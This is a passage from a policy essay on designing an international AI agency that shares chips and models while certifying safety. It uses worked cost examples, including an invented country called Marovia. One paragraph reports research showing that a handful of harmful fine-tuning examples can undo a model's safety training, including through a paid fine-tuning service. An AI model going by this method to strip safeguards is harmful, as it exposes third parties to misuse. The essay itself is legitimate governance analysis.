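Some people at the leading developers have at least discussed holding back for safety. Kaplan describes a proposal that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made in November 2026. Each developer would adopt common limits, based on measurements of its models, and promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan is eager to work on shared measures for this. But a proposal is easy to make, and it doesn't show what a developer would do if a rival was about to release a better model.

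Developers also have commercial reasons to fix faults that their customers would notice, such as a model deceiving its users. They have much less reason to hold back a model that serves customers well but also helps a criminal attack a hospital.

AI companies also compete more directly than power plants do. After a reactor accident, a neighbouring plant has little to gain and may face new inspections. After an AI accident, customers might distrust all AI, or they might switch to another company's model the same day. Dennis and colleagues report that researchers worry this kind of competition pushes developers to cut safety testing.

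Suppose there are six developers, and an accident would cost the one responsible $10 billion. One of them could run extra tests that would lower its chance of an accident by one percentage point, saving it $100 million on average. But the tests would also delay its new model and cost it $150 million in sales, so it skips them. Its rivals would pick up $120 million of those sales, so the delay would cost the industry only $30 million.

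| After an accident | Expected saving for the industry | Would an industry-wide promoter want the tests? |
|---|---|---|
| The public blames all AI, and each rival loses $2 billion | $200 million | Yes |
| Some customers switch, and each rival gains $1 billion | $50 million | Yes |
| Most customers switch, and each rival gains $1.8 billion | $10 million | No |

Competition is a strong argument against relying on developers to test their own models, but a weaker one against an agency that promotes the whole industry, because such an agency need not care which company makes a sale. It would still undervalue tests if customers moved to a competitor after an accident, or if the victims were people who had never bought AI. It would also be under pressure if its members judged it by how quickly they got new models, because every delay would count as a failure.

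Common safety work can also increase the total risk. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety sometimes does this, because developers respond by deploying less mature systems sooner. An agency eager to see AI spread would be poorly placed to tell developers to slow down.

The growth argument therefore holds for visible failures that customers would blame on AI in general. Nobody yet knows how many AI accidents will be like this, because the industry has had no equivalent of Chernobyl.

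### What control over chips would be worth

An AI agency that only gave advice could still use the fourth defence, that it has little power worth capturing, but Belfield's agency could not, because it would decide which countries may import large numbers of advanced chips.

Suppose a country wants 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, and half the price is profit for the seller. A favourable certificate is then worth $1.5 billion to the seller. In the flood barrier example, softening one of the IAEA's recommendations was worth €29 million to all the owners together. The importing government would also value the chip certificate highly, since it might have promised voters a national AI industry.

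Pressure could also come from the governments that control exports. In August 2025 the US government agreed to let the American companies Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Gomes sees this as a sign that governments may be willing to use commercial arrangements in AI governance, though the deal's legality is disputed. The deal also illustrates a conflict of interest that an agency should avoid, because an authority that earns money from each approval has a reason to approve. The Seabed Authority may face the same conflict when mining royalties begin.

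An exporting government might also want the agency to refuse a rival's ally for reasons unrelated to safety. Dennis and colleagues describe a more cynical possibility, in which leading states restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to ease the restrictions in exchange for concessions. States could use an agency that granted access to make such a bargain.

Companies may also try to weaken an inspector before it exists. Belfield writes that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the biological weapons treaty because it feared losing trade secrets. The United States rejected the proposed inspections in 2001. It said a cheat could still hide work at undeclared sites, but Wasil and colleagues also cite concern about companies' confidential information.

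The defence therefore fails for the proposals that would do the most for safety. A government that wants an agency to control chips or verify compliance has to find another way to protect the agency from capture.

### When sharing spreads the danger

The IAEA can send a hospital radioactive isotopes to treat cancer without adding much to the risk of a reactor accident or a bomb. The hospital uses the isotopes on patients, and many isotopes decay within days. An AI model does not decay, and anyone with a copy can make more. Dennis and colleagues point out that once a capable model has spread widely, it may be impossible to restrict its use or recall it.

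Safeguards inside the model are only a partial answer. Gomes describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues undid a model's safety training with ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples could do the same in minutes. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can try this without the developer knowing. Qi and colleagues' method also worked on a model that OpenAI let customers adapt through a paid service, so keeping a model on the company's own servers isn't enough if customers can retrain it.

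An agency could still share much at low risk. Internet cables provide no dangerous capability by themselves, and a tool that only reads X-rays is much closer in risk to the isotopes than to a general-purpose model. Among the more powerful things an agency could share, remote access to models and computing power is easier to take back than chips, and chips are easier to take back than a downloaded model. Promoting AI by sharing the most capable downloadable models would create the danger that the agency's safety function is supposed to prevent.

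Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, counters that restricting access can undermine safety. People who cannot get a model through a supervised service may turn to smuggled chips, foreign suppliers or an open-weight model on their own machines, where nobody can see what they are doing.

Whether refusal backfires depends on how many people find another route and how dangerous that route is. Let r be the risk from each user under supervision, u the risk from each user without it, and m the share of refused users who go elsewhere. Refusing access increases the total risk if

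m·u > r.

If unsupervised use is four times as dangerous as supervised use, refusing users increases the risk when more than a quarter of them go elsewhere. If the only alternatives are much less capable models, unsupervised use may be no more dangerous than supervised use, and refusal will then almost always reduce the risk.

Gomes's evidence shows that people do find other routes, but not how many people do. The smuggling case shows that chips leak across borders, although Belfield thought the total leakage was small. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% knew or suspected that their employees were using forbidden AI tools, but what office workers do with chatbots is a poor guide to what a government would do if an agency refused it 20,000 chips. DeepSeek is a more persuasive example, because export controls did not stop the company from building a strong model and giving it away.

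However, Gomes objects only to restrictions that leave people with no supervised alternative, and expects subsidised, monitored cloud services to keep more users where auditors can see them. This is probably the best argument for connecting benefit-sharing to safety rules, because an agency that can offer a safer substitute can refuse the dangerous version with less risk of driving the applicant away.

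### Three designs and one applicant

Suppose Marovia, an invented country of 30 million people, asks for 20,000 subsidised chips for a national data centre. It wants to improve its hospitals and start an AI industry. Safety reviewers find that the data centre is easy to break into and that nobody would notice if a customer trained a dangerous model there. Marovia could fix both problems in a year. Another supplier has offered it older chips with no conditions.

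In this example, theft or misuse would cause $10 billion of harm, nearly all of it outside Marovia. The chance of this during the first year is 2% if the chips arrive immediately, 1.5% if Marovia buys the older chips, and 0.3% if it uses a supervised cloud service while it fixes the faults.

| First year | Benefit to Marovia | Expected harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency delivers the chips immediately | $100 million | $200 million | −$100 million |
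| Marovia waits and gets nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Marovia buys from the other supplier | $50 million | $150 million | −$100 million |
| Marovia uses a supervised cloud service | $60 million | $30 million | $30 million |

The cloud service is the best choice, and the chips can follow once Marovia has made its repairs. Marovia's chance of getting this outcome depends on who decides.

In a single agency, the reviewers would report to a director who also runs the access programme. A careful director could arrange the cloud service quickly, because the same staff would understand both the application and the faults. But a director who has promised donors ten new data centres by December would be tempted to send the chips and accept Marovia's assurance that it will make the repairs later. The agency would get credit for opening the data centre, while the harm is unlikely and would mostly fall on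 other countries. Marovia's government would also prefer immediate delivery, because it counts the $100 million and ignores most of the risk.

A second design keeps one agency but gives its access and safety branches separate budgets and heads, with each head appointed by the member states. The safety branch publishes its reviews. This goes further than the IAEA, whose departments share a Director General and which conducts reviews only when invited. The access branch could still ask the agency's board to approve the chips, but neighbouring countries and the chip makers would know about the faults. The board would then find it easier to insist on the cloud service.

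The safety branch could not publish everything, though. It would have to withhold details that could help someone break into the data centre, and companies would want to redact details of their models. The same board would set the safety branch's budget every year, and many of its members might be waiting for chips of their own. If they resented repeated refusals, they could cut the budget without overruling any review.

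In a third design, an access body may deliver chips only if a separate safety body has certified the country. The safety body has no delivery targets and gets its money from fixed contributions. It would refuse to certify Marovia for chips, and the access body's director could not overrule it.

This design could fail because the safety body is too cautious. People would blame it for an accident but not for a hospital system that Marovia never built, so its officials would have little reason to hurry. If they said no, Marovia might wait, or it might buy from the other supplier and do as much net harm as if the agency had sent the chips. Two bodies would also mean two sets of lawyers and two negotiations.

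The members could reduce these problems with separate certificates for cloud access, chips and downloadable models. Marovia could then qualify for the cloud certificate in a few weeks. A deadline for each decision would discourage delay, and the safety body could train Marovia's inspectors, as Ho and colleagues propose. The OPCW's council needs a three-quarters majority to stop a surprise inspection, and members could require the same majority to overturn a refusal on appeal.

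Chips that need a regularly renewed licence would make all three designs safer. Gomes proposes that such chips lose some of their abilities if their owner misses a check-in. The access body could then partly reverse a mistake, although most chips already in use lack this feature.

Two linked bodies look like the best choice for chips and the most capable downloadable models, because mistakes are hard to undo and the pressure to approve would be strong. The second design is probably good enough for supervised cloud access, which the agency can withdraw. A single agency could handle internet cables, teacher training and simple medical tools without much conflict of interest.

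Even the two linked bodies would need outside help. If the supplier of the older chips can deliver them to Marovia next month, the safety body's refusal will have little effect unless that supplier's government agrees to respect it.
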